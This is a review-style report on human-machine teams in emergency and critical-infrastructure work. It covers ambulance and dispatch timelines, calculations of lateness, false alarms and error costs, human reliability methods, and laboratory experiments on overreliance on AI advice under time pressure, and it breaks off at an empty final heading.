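# Human-Machine Teams in Emergencies and Critical Infrastructure: Time Pressure, Costly Errors and Design Requirements

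## What sets emergency and control-room work apart

A human-machine team is one or more people and an automated or AI system whose actions depend on each other in a shared task. Such teams work in ambulance dispatch, emergency departments, power-grid control rooms, air traffic control and financial markets. A dispatcher may have software that flags a possible cardiac arrest during a call, and a grid operator works with protective equipment that automatically disconnects a faulty line. In all these settings, people can't control the pace of events and have minutes or seconds to respond. A wrong or late response can lead to a death or the failure of a system that millions of people depend on.

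NEMSIS (2026), the US national registry of ambulance responses, holds 63.6 million activations for 2025, including transfers between hospitals and standby duty as well as 911 calls. Most of this work is not urgent. In NEMSIS's *National EMS Data Report 2024* (2025), only 33% of the journeys from the scene ran as emergencies. The same crews, with the same equipment, move between routine and emergency work, often with little warning, and a system that suits one may not suit the other.

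### Decision aids, automation and teammates

A decision aid informs or advises a person, who then decides. Automation that acts by itself carries out the task, and a takeover is when a person resumes a task the machine had been doing. Neither definition depends on how the machine works inside. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reserves "AI" for systems that learn patterns from data and "automation" for systems that follow fixed procedures, such as a device that compresses a patient's chest. But even a very simple machine can act alone. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022), a US expert committee's review written mainly with military operations in mind, gives the example of space hardware that puts itself into a "safe mode" when it detects certain conditions.

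Researchers disagree about whether a machine can be a teammate. The committee counts a system as a team member only if it has some autonomy and its work and the people's work are interdependent. A soldier's map or helmet does not qualify, however much the soldier relies on it, and neither would a screen that only displays a risk score. The broader definition above includes the risk score, provided that the person acts on it and it responds to what the person enters. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the word "teammate" because he thinks people will expect more of one than designers can deliver. He prefers terms such as "supertools" that make clear who is in charge. The committee concedes that AI systems of the time fell well short of a good teammate, but it keeps the word as a goal and adds that team members need not have equal authority.

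Asking whether a person has meaningful human control is more useful than arguing over the word. The committee takes this test from a NATO working group. It requires, among other things, that the person have time to engage with the system and change what it does. An operator who has full authority to overrule a machine but only four seconds to do so may therefore have no meaningful control.

### One call, from pickup to handover

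Hou and colleagues divide an ambulance response into ten stages: the dispatch call, the drive to the scene, arrival, first contact with the patient, assessment, treatment, departure, the drive to the hospital, the work at the hospital, and the reporting and review afterwards. Responsibility for decisions passes from one person to another during the response, for example when a man collapses at home in cardiac arrest and his heart no longer pumps blood.

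The call-taker makes the first decision, based only on a voice on the phone. *A tailored e-learning program to improve handover* describes the Dutch system, in which an intake nurse questions the caller and sorts the problem. A dispatch nurse then uses protocols to decide whether to send an ambulance and whether it should arrive within 15 minutes, within 30, or at a planned time. Cardiac arrest is hard to recognise by phone. *Outline and validation of a new dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation educational bundle* cites studies in which dispatchers' success rates range from 46% to 98%.

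Recognition is also only part of the delay. *Performance of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation integrating with mouth-and-nose covering instructions* reports that, in 406 calls from outside the COVID-19 period, the median time from pickup was 71 seconds to recognition and 246 seconds to the first chest compression. An instant and perfect detector would have removed less than a third of the wait. Dispatchers spend the rest getting an untrained, frightened person to act. In *What factors delay initiation of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest?*, Farquharson, Johnston and colleagues (2026) timed 200 recorded Scottish calls in which the call-handler had already recognised the arrest. Getting the address and phone number took a median of 36 seconds, and 151 seconds passed between recognition and the first compression. Callers had to put the phone down or move a heavy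 spouse onto the floor, and the slowest took more than 11 minutes to lay the patient flat. On the usual estimate that the chance of survival falls by 10% for each minute without compressions, those 151 seconds reduced the patient's chance of survival by about a quarter.

Meanwhile the crew is on the road with the dispatcher's summary. Dercksen, Struys and colleagues (2024), in *The nature, sequence and duration of professional activities*, had Dutch ambulance staff wear camera glasses on 28 cases. On average, the crews took 7 minutes to reach the scene, spent 25 there and drove for 12 to the hospital. In the Netherlands, an ambulance nurse or paramedic makes the clinical decisions, under national protocols and with a doctor on call by phone. Diagnosis took more than four times as long as treatment and sometimes continued after the crew had decided what to do, though the later findings did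 not change the decision in any of the 28 cases. Prehospital times are longer in sparsely populated areas. For Swedish trauma patients, *Prehospital time intervals for trauma patients according to population density levels* reports a median time from call to hospital of 69 minutes in these areas, compared with 50 in densely populated ones. In the most serious calls, paramedics form a plan while already carrying it out, according to *Creative adapting in a fluid environment*.

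The hospital team starts making decisions before it sees the patient. Crews phone or message ahead, but *The quality of pre-announcement communication and the accuracy of estimated arrival time* found that these notices often lacked vital signs and that patients regularly arrived more than five minutes later than estimated. Neither problem was associated with more deaths or complications. *Five seconds to safety* describes a routine in which the team leader takes a five-second look at the door to judge whether the prepared plan is still safe, before hearing the structured handover.

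In *Diagnostic agreement between emergency medical service and emergency department physicians*, the crew's diagnosis matched the emergency department's in 79% of 781 Dutch patients, but in only 41% of acute internal emergencies. Triage errors in the emergency department can then cause further delay. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* covers 5,929 patients with a brain haemorrhage, a torn aorta or a major heart attack, a third of whom got too low a priority. Haemorrhage patients in that group waited 33 minutes longer for drugs to lower their blood pressure, but too low a priority made no significant difference for heart attack patients.

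### Four features that make each other worse

Emergency and control-room work differs from everyday office work in four ways: there is little time, errors have serious and often irreversible consequences, information is incomplete or unfamiliar, and the people deciding are under stress. Someone who uses AI to draft an office letter can reread the draft, look up a doubtful figure or wait until tomorrow, and can correct a missed mistake with a second letter.

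A team is short of time when the time required to notice, decide and act is longer than the time available before action comes too late. In that case even a perfect decision won't help. Planners can often compare the two times in advance.

A team that misses fewer real emergencies usually raises more false alarms, and an ambulance on a needless urgent run cannot answer the next call. *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway* reports both kinds of error among 3,633 patients. Dispatchers gave high priority to 85% of the severely injured, missing the other 15%, but also to 89% of everyone else. Only 38% of the patients given high priority were severely injured. This share, the positive predictive value, depends on the base rate, which is how common the event is among all the cases examined. The figures imply a base rate of about 39%, so a high priority gave the crew almost no information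 about how badly a patient was hurt.

Information reaches the team second-hand and partly wrong. One clinician told Hou and colleagues that under New York's dispatch codes a hurt toe and an amputation both come over the radio as a major injury, and that some "abdominal pain" calls had turned out to be full cardiac arrests. Other events are new to everybody. A freak storm or a market panic can change conditions so much that a model's training data become a poor guide to the present. Engineers call this distribution shift, and the model's output may look as confident during it as it did before.

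Scottish callers showed anger, panic, shock or distress in 45.5% of the calls that Farquharson and colleagues analysed. Acute stress also narrows attention in trained responders, an effect researchers have measured in simulations.

These features compound. When an error could do serious harm, people need to check their decisions, but they lack the time. Incomplete information calls for another question or test, which also takes time. Stress makes a person less likely to notice the one detail that does not fit. Delay also counts as an error here, which it rarely does in an office. If a dispatcher spends an extra minute confirming a suspected cardiac arrest and the suspicion was right, the delay has harmed the patient. The usual advice to check an AI's output before acting on it assumes that checking does little harm compared with a mistake, but in the gravest emergencies it may do as much.

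Time pressure varies during an emergency response. It is worst at particular moments, above all during the call and in the first contact with a critically ill patient. The Dutch crews had 25 minutes on the scene and spent most of their working time on diagnosis, and Dercksen and colleagues argue that taking extra minutes can be worthwhile in a complex case.

### How people decide without comparing options

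Fast decisions depend on situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. A grid operator perceives that a line is carrying more current than usual, understands that it has picked up the load of another line that just failed, and projects that it will overheat within minutes unless someone reduces the flow. Each level can fail separately. A paramedic can miss a radio message, two colleagues can interpret the same vital signs differently, and a crew can fail to foresee that a treatment will not be enough.

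The National Academies cite 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance, but do not thereby establish how many other studies looked for the link and found none. They also stress that the person who needs situation awareness must have it. Data held by a colleague or a computer do not help a dispatcher who has never seen them. Automation complicates this, because people who only watch a machine notice failures more slowly than people doing the task themselves.

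Experienced fire commanders rarely used this awareness to compare options, which surprised the researchers who first looked closely. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco asked commanders about difficult, non-routine incidents. Across 156 decision points, they found signs that a commander had compared two or more options side by side in fewer than 12%. In over 80%, the commander recognised the situation as a familiar type and took the action that went with it. They named this recognition-primed decision making. *Assessing Military Professionals’ Endorsement of Decision-Making Assumptions* describes it in two steps. The expert first reads the cues, which bring with them expectations and plausible goals, and then imagines carrying out the typical response to see whether it would work. If it would, the expert acts; if not, the expert adjusts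 it or turns to the next one.

The evidence consists of commanders' own accounts after the event, and they may not remember, or ever have noticed, a comparison that took half a second. Daniel Kahneman, known for studying biased judgement, and Klein, known for studying expert skill, concluded in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) that whether such recognition deserves trust depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had the chance to learn its regularities. A paramedic who sees chest pain every week has far more chance to learn from experience than a grid operator, who may go through a whole career without a regional blackout.

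Unfamiliar events do force people to work out what to do. *A retrospective observational study of medical incident command and decision-making* found that medical commanders responding to the 2011 Oslo bombing combined recognition with decisions they had to construct on the spot. Knowing when to switch between the two is difficult. *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures* tested 43 firefighters in one scenario that justified departing from standard procedure and one that did not, and only five used their discretion in the first but not the second. If experts rely mainly on recognition, a machine that ranks five options with percentages supports a comparison that most of them never make. It would probably help them more by pointing out the cue that does not fit the pattern.

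Machine advice can distort recognition. Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong. Much of it comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, even when that means overturning a correct judgement. Anchoring is the broader tendency to give too much weight to the first estimate one sees, whatever its source. A dispatcher's report of "abdominal pain" can anchor a crew as firmly as a computer's risk score. It therefore matters whether advice appears before a person has made a first decision, which experimenters call AI-before, or only afterwards, which they call AI-after. AI-after protects the person's own first reading of the case but takes some seconds longer.

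### What each kind of evidence can show

Calculation can rule out a plan, for instance when a person would need more time to take over from the machine than the emergency allows, but it cannot predict how people will behave. Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a single factor, such as a time limit, by assigning people at random to different conditions, but their participants are mostly not professionals and have little at stake. Experiments with clinicians involve real experts, though the patients exist only on paper or on a screen. In a simulator, researchers can stage a machine failure that would be unethical to cause in a real ambulance or cockpit and watch how a whole team copes, but everyone knows something is about to go wrong.

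Live deployments provide the most direct evidence on what matters most, whether patients or systems fare better. But unless the deployment is randomised, staffing, training and caseload tend to change along with the software, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Accident investigations reconstruct events in more detail than any experiment, but they start from disasters and so do not show how often the same arrangement worked. Interviews and surveys reveal workarounds and worries that outsiders would not think to measure, though they are weak evidence of whether a tool improves decisions because people often misjudge how much they rely on it.

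The controlled evidence also comes from an uneven mix of settings. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 experiments from 2015 to 2025 on people working with AI. The largest group belonged to no particular industry. Computer games made up a substantial share, alongside aviation, the military, healthcare and emergency response. The review did not grade the quality of individual studies, and it calls for longer studies in real working conditions.

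## Time budgets and error costs: what can be calculated in advance

Before anyone buys an aid, simple arithmetic can show whether the team would act in time, how many alerts would be right, and whether a person should confirm an alert before the team responds. The numbers in the worked examples are invented unless credited to a source.

### The chance of being too late

Laws and industry standards set some limits on the time available, and physics sets the rest. Crews and circumstances vary, so a planner needs to know the probability that a team will be too late.

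Nuclear engineers have worked this out in the most detail. NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022), a manual by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defines the chance of lateness as P(time required > time available). It recommends a lognormal distribution for the time required, in which most crews finish near the median and a few take far longer. Of four distributions that researchers compared with recorded completion times of reactor operators, the lognormal fitted best. If the time available is a known number, the formula is:

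P(late) = 1 − Φ( ln(time available ÷ median time required) ÷ spread )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and the spread is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the times. Suppose a team needs a median of 8 minutes with a spread of 0.5, so that one response in twenty takes more than 18 minutes. If 15 minutes are available, ln(15 ÷ 8) ÷ 0.5 is about 1.26, which means that about 10% of responses take too long. The table compares this team with two improved versions.

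| Invented case | Median | Spread | Late with 15 min available | Late with 10 min available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team without an aid | 8 min | 0.5 | 10% | 33% |
| Aid that speeds up every response | 5 min | 0.5 | 1.4% | 8% |
| Same median, more consistent times | 8 min | 0.28 | 1.2% | 21% |

With 15 minutes available, speeding up the slow responses achieves as much as taking three minutes off the median. With 10 minutes it achieves far less, because even a typical response then leaves little time to spare. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, derived the 0.28 from recorded completion times in nuclear control rooms. NRC warns that it may be too optimistic for work elsewhere, and an ambulance crew's times probably vary more because of traffic and stairs.

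A vendor's figure for the median time saved can therefore mislead, because occasional long delays hardly change the median. For example, the aid might cut the median to 5 minutes in 95% of cases but send the team after the wrong problem in the other 5%, where the median rises to 15 minutes. With 15 minutes available, the overall chance of lateness would be 3.8% instead of 1.4%, and about two-thirds of the late responses would come from that 5% of cases.

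The time available is uncertain too. The NRC allows analysts to enter a single value for it but cautions that they will then underestimate the risk. For the consistent team in the table, letting the time available vary around 15 minutes with a spread of 0.3 raises the chance of lateness from 1.2% to about 6%, because a slow response sometimes coincides with a fast-moving emergency. The NRC's software does not accept a single value for the time required.

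Analysts also have to measure time to the right endpoint. In the manual, the time required runs until the plant reaches a safe condition, which can be long after an operator has opened the valve. For a cardiac arrest, the equivalent endpoint is the first chest compression. The method also works on very short timescales, and NRC staff have applied it to a confined-space scenario with 60 seconds available.

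A team can also act in time but make the wrong decision. The manual calculates the total chance of failure as 1 − (1 − chance of error) × (1 − chance of lateness). With 15 minutes available, the team without an aid fails in about 15% of cases if it makes the wrong decision 5% of the time. The faster aid cuts lateness to 1.4%, but it loses its advantage if it raises wrong decisions from 5% to 14%. Evaluators need to measure both speed and accuracy to tell whether such an aid helps.

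### Why most alerts for rare events are false

Suppose software screens 100,000 calls, and 100 of them, or 1 in 1,000, involve the emergency it is designed to detect. Its sensitivity is 95%, so it flags 95 of the 100. Its specificity is 98%, so it wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,900 calls, or 1,998. Of its 2,093 alerts, 95 are correct, a positive predictive value of 4.5%.

Better sensitivity would barely change this. If the detector caught all 100 emergencies, only 4.8% of its alerts would be correct. That share would rise to 32% if specificity increased from 98% to 99.8%, or if the original detector were used where the emergency is ten times as common. A hospital that buys a detector based on a trial among very sick patients should expect a much lower share of correct alerts on its ordinary wards than in the trial.

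*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes the "cry-wolf effect", in which frequent false alarms lead operators to ignore a system's advice even when it is right. It also notes that designers who insist on few misses push the false-alarm rate up further when the hazard is rare. An operator who has answered twenty false alerts in a row has good reason to think the detector is often wrong, but whether to answer the next alert depends on the error costs.

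### When a doubtful alert is worth heeding

Let p be the probability that an alert is right. Responding to it wastes the cost of a false alarm with probability 1 − p, and ignoring it incurs the cost of a miss with probability p. Responding is cheaper on average when:

p > false-alarm cost ÷ (false-alarm cost + miss cost)

If a miss does 200 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for responding is 1 ÷ 201, or about 0.5%. The detector's alerts are right 4.5% of the time, nine times the threshold. Ignoring an alert does as much harm, on average, as 9 false alarms, while responding does slightly less harm than one. An alert that is wrong about 95% of the time can therefore be well worth heeding, and a dispatcher who dismisses it for being wrong so often is making an understandable mistake.

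This version of the rule assumes that a response prevents the harm. If it only sometimes succeeds, the miss cost has to be multiplied by the chance of success. For the team that was late in 33% of cases, the threshold would be about 0.7%, and the alert would still justify a response. If help would arrive in time in only 10% of cases, the threshold would be 4.8%, and the same alert would no longer justify one. A faster response lowers the threshold and can therefore make a mediocre detector worth using.

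The rule also treats each alert separately, although all the alerts draw on the same crews. Answering every alert means 22 responses for each real emergency found. When crews are idle, a false alarm uses fuel and disturbs their sleep, but on a busy night it may also leave another patient waiting. If each false alarm had a 1 in 10 chance of causing a miss elsewhere, a miss would be only ten times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold for responding would rise to 9%. A service could therefore reasonably answer an alert when crews are idle that it would set aside when they are busy.

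### Choosing between a person and a machine

The same inputs can show whether a person or a machine should watch for the emergency. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) bases this choice on expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The analyst supplies the rates of misses and false alarms for the person and for the machine, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the prior probability that something has failed.

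If only error costs matter, the candidates can be compared by their expected cost per call, which is base rate × miss rate × miss cost, plus (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate × false-alarm cost. Suppose that the machine, as before, misses 5% of emergencies and raises false alarms on 2% of other calls, while a person misses 15% but raises false alarms on only 0.5%. If 1 in 1,000 calls is an emergency, a false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs 200, the expected cost per call is 0.030 units for the machine and 0.035 for the person, which makes the machine slightly better.

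Modest changes in the assumptions reverse that result. The person becomes the better choice if a miss is less than 150 times as bad as a false alarm, or if the ratio stays at 200 but the emergency occurs in 1 call out of 2,000. Two cities with the same software and equally skilled staff could therefore correctly make opposite decisions if they weigh misses differently or differ in how often the emergency occurs.

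Sheridan and Parasuraman point out that the criterion can also be used to compare modes of automation. This matters because few organisations choose simply between a person and a machine. More often, the machine raises an alert and a person confirms it.

### The price of a human check

Human confirmation is worthwhile when it prevents more harm from errors than its delay causes. In the earlier example, 95 of the 2,093 alerts are right. A checker who rejects 80% of the false alerts prevents 1,598 false alarms, at one unit of harm each. The checker also wrongly rejects 5% of the true alerts, or 4.75 emergencies, at 200 units each, for a loss of 950 units. Before counting the harm from delay, the net gain is 648 units.

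Suppose each minute of delay does a real patient a tenth as much harm as a miss, or 20 units, in line with the usual estimate for cardiac arrest. A one-minute check then delays about 90 real patients, causing 1,805 units of harm in total, nearly three times its benefit. The check is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 22 seconds.

If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, instead of 200 times, and a minute's wait still does a tenth as much harm as a miss, the same check is worth making if it takes up to three minutes. Slow confirmation suits decisions where acting on a false alarm does a lot of harm, such as cutting off power to a district or halting a market.

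In the first example, a checker who rejected fewer than 48% of the false alerts would do net harm even if the check took no time, because the harm from wrongly rejecting real emergencies would outweigh the savings from rejecting false alerts. A person who listens again to the same muffled call that misled the software may well fall short of 48%, but someone who asks the caller a new question has a better chance of reaching it.

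When the first step is reversible, the team can act and check at the same time. A dispatcher can send an ambulance immediately and recall it a minute later, so checking does not delay the response. A pilot who has braked hard at takeoff speed cannot reverse that decision.

### Who should decide to abort a takeoff

If an engine fails during the takeoff run, pilots have only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide and start to brake (Inagaki, 2003, *Adaptive Automation*). The standard rule is to stop if the aircraft is slower than a speed called V1 and to continue if it has reached V1, because above V1 there may not be enough runway left to stop.

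In a worked example for business-jet pilots by Code7700 (2019), starting to brake two seconds after V1 adds 500 feet to the stopping distance and puts the aircraft off the end of the runway. One manufacturer's figures allow 1 to 1.25 seconds for the pilot's reaction, and that time must elapse before V1.

Inagaki compared the expected losses from leaving the decision to the pilot and from giving it to the computer after an engine-failure alert. In the model, the alert can be false. The pilot can misread the situation, because a burst tyre or a bird strike may feel like an engine failure, or can hesitate without deciding whether the engine has failed. Wrong and late decisions both cause losses that depend on the circumstances.

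He proved that, under these assumptions, neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. Well below V1, the pilot should decide, because there is time to catch a false alert. Very close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate, because braking after hesitating would be too late. At speeds in between, the answer depends on the situation. The calculation is the same as for human confirmation, with the harm from delay rising steeply within a few seconds.

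Many designers hold that a person must always have the final say, a principle called human-centred automation. Inagaki's answer draws on the engineer William Rouse, who observed that people most need an aid when they have the least attention to spare for managing it. Anyone with time to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task alone. The proof shows what would be lost by following the principle if the model's assumptions hold, but it does not refute the principle. Regulators may decide to accept that loss, for instance because they doubt the sensor's stated reliability.

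Better displays recover some of the loss. A conventional cockpit shows "Engine failure", which means stop before V1 and go after it, so the pilot has to interpret the message with little time to decide. *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) reports an experiment in which showing "Go" or "Abort" worked better. NASA had already evaluated a display that gave explicit go or no-go advice and continually updated the point on the runway where the aircraft could stop (Middleton, Srivatsan and Person, 1994). But according to Inagaki, shifting authority between pilot and computer made decisions more accurate than the improved display alone did.

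Inagaki also reports a computer simulation of a burst tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator, which compared three ways for the operator and the machine to share the emergency procedure. The machine either acted only after the operator approved, acted unless the operator vetoed the step within a limited time, or acted first and then informed the operator. The veto design had the shortest expected completion time, and acting first produced the lowest mental workload. The operators were also simulated, so their workload was calculated rather than measured in people.

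### Putting a number on haste and stress

All these calculations require human error rates, which rise under pressure. Human reliability analysis is the branch of engineering that estimates them. One widely used method, SPAR-H, multiplies a basic error rate by a factor for each condition that helps or hinders the person. The NRC published it in 2005 for nuclear plants.

Under NRC guidance, analysts estimate the chance of human error in five steps. They classify the task as diagnosis, action or both; rate eight factors, including time, stress, complexity and training; multiply the basic error rate by the values for those factors; adjust for any earlier error that makes this one more likely; and apply a minimum value. The basic error rate is 1 in 100 for a diagnosis and 1 in 1,000 for an action. Barely adequate time multiplies either rate by 10, while generous extra time can divide it by 10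 or 100. If the time is inadequate, the method sets the chance of failure to 1. High stress multiplies the rate by 2 and extreme stress by 5.

Take a reactor operator who has to work out which pump has failed and start a spare. In normal conditions the chance of failure is 0.01 for the diagnosis plus 0.001 for the action, or 1.1%. With barely adequate time and high stress, both rates rise by a factor of 10 × 2:

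- diagnosis: 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.20
- action: 0.001 × 10 × 2 = 0.02
- total: 0.22, or 22%

The same operator doing the same task is now twenty times as likely to fail. Adding more factors soon produces probabilities above 1. With barely adequate time (10), extreme stress (5) and a highly complex problem (5), the multiplier is 250 and the calculated probability of a wrong diagnosis is 2.5. When three or more factors are unfavourable, SPAR-H uses a corrected formula, rate × multiplier ÷ (rate × (multiplier − 1) + 1), which gives 72% in this example.

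The multipliers look more exact than they are. Boring and Blackman of Idaho National Laboratory investigated their origins because the method's documentation had gaps, and most trace to an older handbook of error rates. Stress and complexity also tend to rise together, so multiplying by both can count the same difficulty twice.

The NRC's 2022 method adds the factors' effects instead of multiplying them. Two factors with weights of 10 and 2 multiply the basic rate by 11 under addition and by 20 under multiplication. With weights of 10, 5 and 5, the results are 18 and 250. The newer method has its own weights, so this comparison shows only the effect of the choice of arithmetic. Hunter, Pan and colleagues report that the NRC is exploring a move from SPAR-H to the newer method for assessing events at plants.

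SPAR-H and the lognormal model differ even more on the effect of time itself. For a diagnosis, SPAR-H counts time as "barely adequate" when the operator has about two-thirds of the average time required, and puts the chance of error at 10%. Under the lognormal model, that operator would be late in about 70% of cases with a spread of 0.5, and in about 90% with a spread of 0.28. The gap arises partly because the lognormal model assumes a normal working pace, while real operators speed up when they have to. Only experiments can show how much they can speed up before they start making mistakes. Until those are done, either method gives a rough guide, best suited to ranking designs from safer to riskier.

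### When the person and the machine make the same mistakes

A common argument for pairing people with machines is that each catches the other's errors, but this helps less when both tend to miss the same emergencies. If the machine misses 5% of emergencies, the person misses 15%, and the two fail independently, the pair misses only 0.75%. However, they usually work from the same evidence. A caller who mumbles, or describes a cardiac arrest as a fainting fit, can mislead both. If the person misses 60% of the emergencies the machine misses, the pair misses 3%, four times as many as if they failed independently. At worst, the person misses everything the machine misses, and the pair is no safer than the machine alone.

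Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, built this overlap into a model of a person and an alarm watching partly correlated, noisy signals. The pair's performance depended heavily on how the person's way of monitoring interacted with the alarm's threshold. Designers usually choose the threshold that best balances detections and false alarms for the alarm alone, but in the model that threshold was not the best for the pair. A hospital therefore cannot assume that an alert threshold tuned in the supplier's laboratory will suit its nurses.

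SPAR-H adjusts the probability of an error that is linked to an earlier one. When the link is strong, the probability becomes (1 + its usual value) ÷ 2, so a second checker who would normally be wrong 5% of the time is wrong 52.5% of the time once the first has erred. More recent NRC guidance has analysts identify what connects the two failures and then model how the first changes the conditions for the second. Both methods concern human errors, so applying them to a person who checks an AI system is an extrapolation, but a reasonable one because automation bias links the person's errors to the system's.

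### When nobody agrees on the cost of a catastrophe

People disagree about how many needless ambulance runs one missed cardiac arrest is worth, and their estimates of the cost of a regional blackout may differ by a factor of a hundred. Some decisions are the same despite this disagreement. For the detector with 4.5% correct alerts, responding to an alert makes sense if a miss is more than 21 times as bad as a false alarm. About 1 in 19,600 calls without an alert is still a real emergency, so ignoring those calls makes sense unless a miss is more than about 19,600 times as bad as a false alarm. Anyone whose estimate lies between those figures should therefore respond to alerts and ignore the other calls.

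Other decisions change with the ratio. The choice between the person and the machine flipped at a ratio of 150, and the longest worthwhile check rose from 22 seconds to three minutes when the ratio fell from 200 to 50. An AI system that recommends an action, rather than only reporting a probability, has such a ratio built in. The supplier may have chosen it or inherited it from a default setting, and the hospital or grid operator may never have seen it.

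Averages are also a questionable guide to disasters that happen once. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value. A well-known alternative is minimax, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It appeals to people who run power grids, because no number of quiet years makes up for a collapse. But it ignores probability, so an operator who followed it strictly would cut off customers at every alarm, however unlikely a collapse was, as long as a collapse would be worse than the cutoff. Cutting off customers can also kill people who depend on medical equipment at home, and an operator who counts only the blackout as a catastrophe will set the threshold for cutting customers off too low.

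## Laboratory experiments on AI advice under time pressure

Calculating lateness and error requires knowing how much people speed up under time pressure and how many more mistakes they make. Experimenters measure both by giving volunteers a task, an AI adviser and a time limit. Most volunteers are lay people recruited online. The "AI" is usually a simple model or a script whose error rate the experimenter controls, so older results are still some evidence of how people behave, but little evidence of how current AI performs.

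### Prescribing for aliens

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked online participants to choose one of five medicines for each of a series of sick aliens. The screen showed the alien's symptoms and a list of rules linking symptoms to medicines. Some rules produced an intermediate symptom that another rule used, so participants had to reason in steps. The best medicine scored 1, a weaker but correct one 0.5 and a wrong one 0.

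The AI recommended the best medicine for about 60% of aliens, a weaker one for 20% and a wrong one for 20%, and gave a one-line reason each time. Participants worked with no AI, with AI-before, with AI-after or with a random mix of the three. Two on-screen timers created the time pressure. One covered the whole session, and the other allowed 60 seconds per alien and turned red when the time ran out, though participants could go over without penalty.

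In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with timers on in every other shift. Overreliance, measured as the share of wrong or weaker recommendations that people copied, rose from 51% without timers to 56% with them in the AI-before condition, a difference that chance could explain. One reason the difference was small is that people who had worked with timers kept up their pace after the timers disappeared. If ambulance crews do the same, haste on urgent calls could carry over into routine ones.

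For the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues therefore gave each of 316 people a single 20-minute session, either with timers or without.

| Arrangement | Score without / with timers | Seconds per alien without / with timers | Overreliance without / with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 / 0.51 | 86 / 44 | – |
| AI-before | 0.77 / 0.74 | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| AI-after | 0.79 / 0.76 | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |
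| Mix | 0.73 / 0.73 | 76 / 54 | 50% / 44% |

Without timers, the three AI arrangements did not differ significantly on any measure. With timers, AI-before was the fastest and produced the most overreliance, but its score was about the same as the others'. Overreliance lowers the score only when the advice is bad, and half of the bad advice here still earned half a point. Copying good advice saved time and earned full marks. Copying advice would do more harm if the AI were wrong more often, for instance after a distribution shift.

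At these average speeds, a person under time pressure would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes with AI-before, scoring 22 points and losing 7.6 to mistakes. With AI-after, the person would treat 22 aliens, score 17 points and lose 5.2. AI-after would therefore be better if a lost point did more than about twice as much harm as a scored point did good. But this depends on a 0.02 difference in average score, which may be due to chance. If the two arrangements are equally accurate, AI-before is better whenever treating the aliens does more good than harm.

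Participants who overrelied on the AI in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten, with or without timers. Personality questionnaires predicted overreliance only weakly. The half of participants who overrelied less scored higher than either the AI alone or people without AI, while the other half generally did not. Some of that gap exists simply because copying fewer bad answers raises the score, but Swaroop and colleagues found much the same pattern when they sorted people by overreliance in the first ten minutes and scored them on the rest.

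On hard puzzles under time pressure, participants in the mixed group who relied more on the AI scored 55% with AI-before and 70% with AI-after. The others scored about the same with either and were faster with AI-before. A system could in principle learn which people rely on it more and hold back its advice from them on hard cases. This comparison was exploratory, so the idea still needs to be tested separately.

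### Wrong advice is hard to shake off

An earlier experiment varied the time allowed directly. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass or fail a course, from ten facts about each student. After 15 practice cases, participants saw the AI's prediction alongside the facts. To encourage anchoring, the researchers exaggerated the AI's accuracy, telling participants it was 85%. In eight of the 36 test cases, they also reversed a correct AI prediction.

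People rejected the reversed prediction 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds per case and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds. The trend was only just statistically significant, so the true effect could be much smaller. On the other cases, people disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time whatever the time limit, so extra time helped them reject bad advice without making them more likely to disagree in general.

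Rastogi and colleagues describe such biases with a formula for the odds a person gives to one answer over the other:

odds = (odds from the evidence)^α × (odds from the AI's advice)^β × (prior odds)^γ

A rational person has all three exponents equal to 1. Someone anchored on the AI has β above 1, and someone who clings to an earlier belief has γ above 1. In an invented example, the evidence favours "fail" by 3 to 1, the AI predicts "pass", and its record justifies odds of 2 to 1 in favour of its prediction. With no prior leaning and β = 1, the person should answer "fail", at odds of 3 to 2. If β = 2, the advice counts as 4 to 1 and the person answers "pass", at odds of 4 to 3.

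Extra time may reduce anchoring on the AI's advice, so Rastogi and colleagues tested giving people more time where the AI was least reliable. In their experiment with 479 people, they allowed 25 seconds for cases in which the AI had low confidence and 10 seconds for the rest. This did not raise overall accuracy, and every group, including people who worked without the AI, scored between 61% and 62%.

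The averages hid a large effect in cases where the AI was both unsure and wrong. People working alone got 61.8% of these cases right, while people who first saw the AI's wrong prediction got only 37.5% right with the same 25 seconds. Accuracy rose to 43.8% when the screen also showed that the AI's confidence was low, but this was still 18 percentage points below the accuracy of people working alone. The experiment cannot show whether the confidence label would have helped without the extra time.

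### When more time means more agreement

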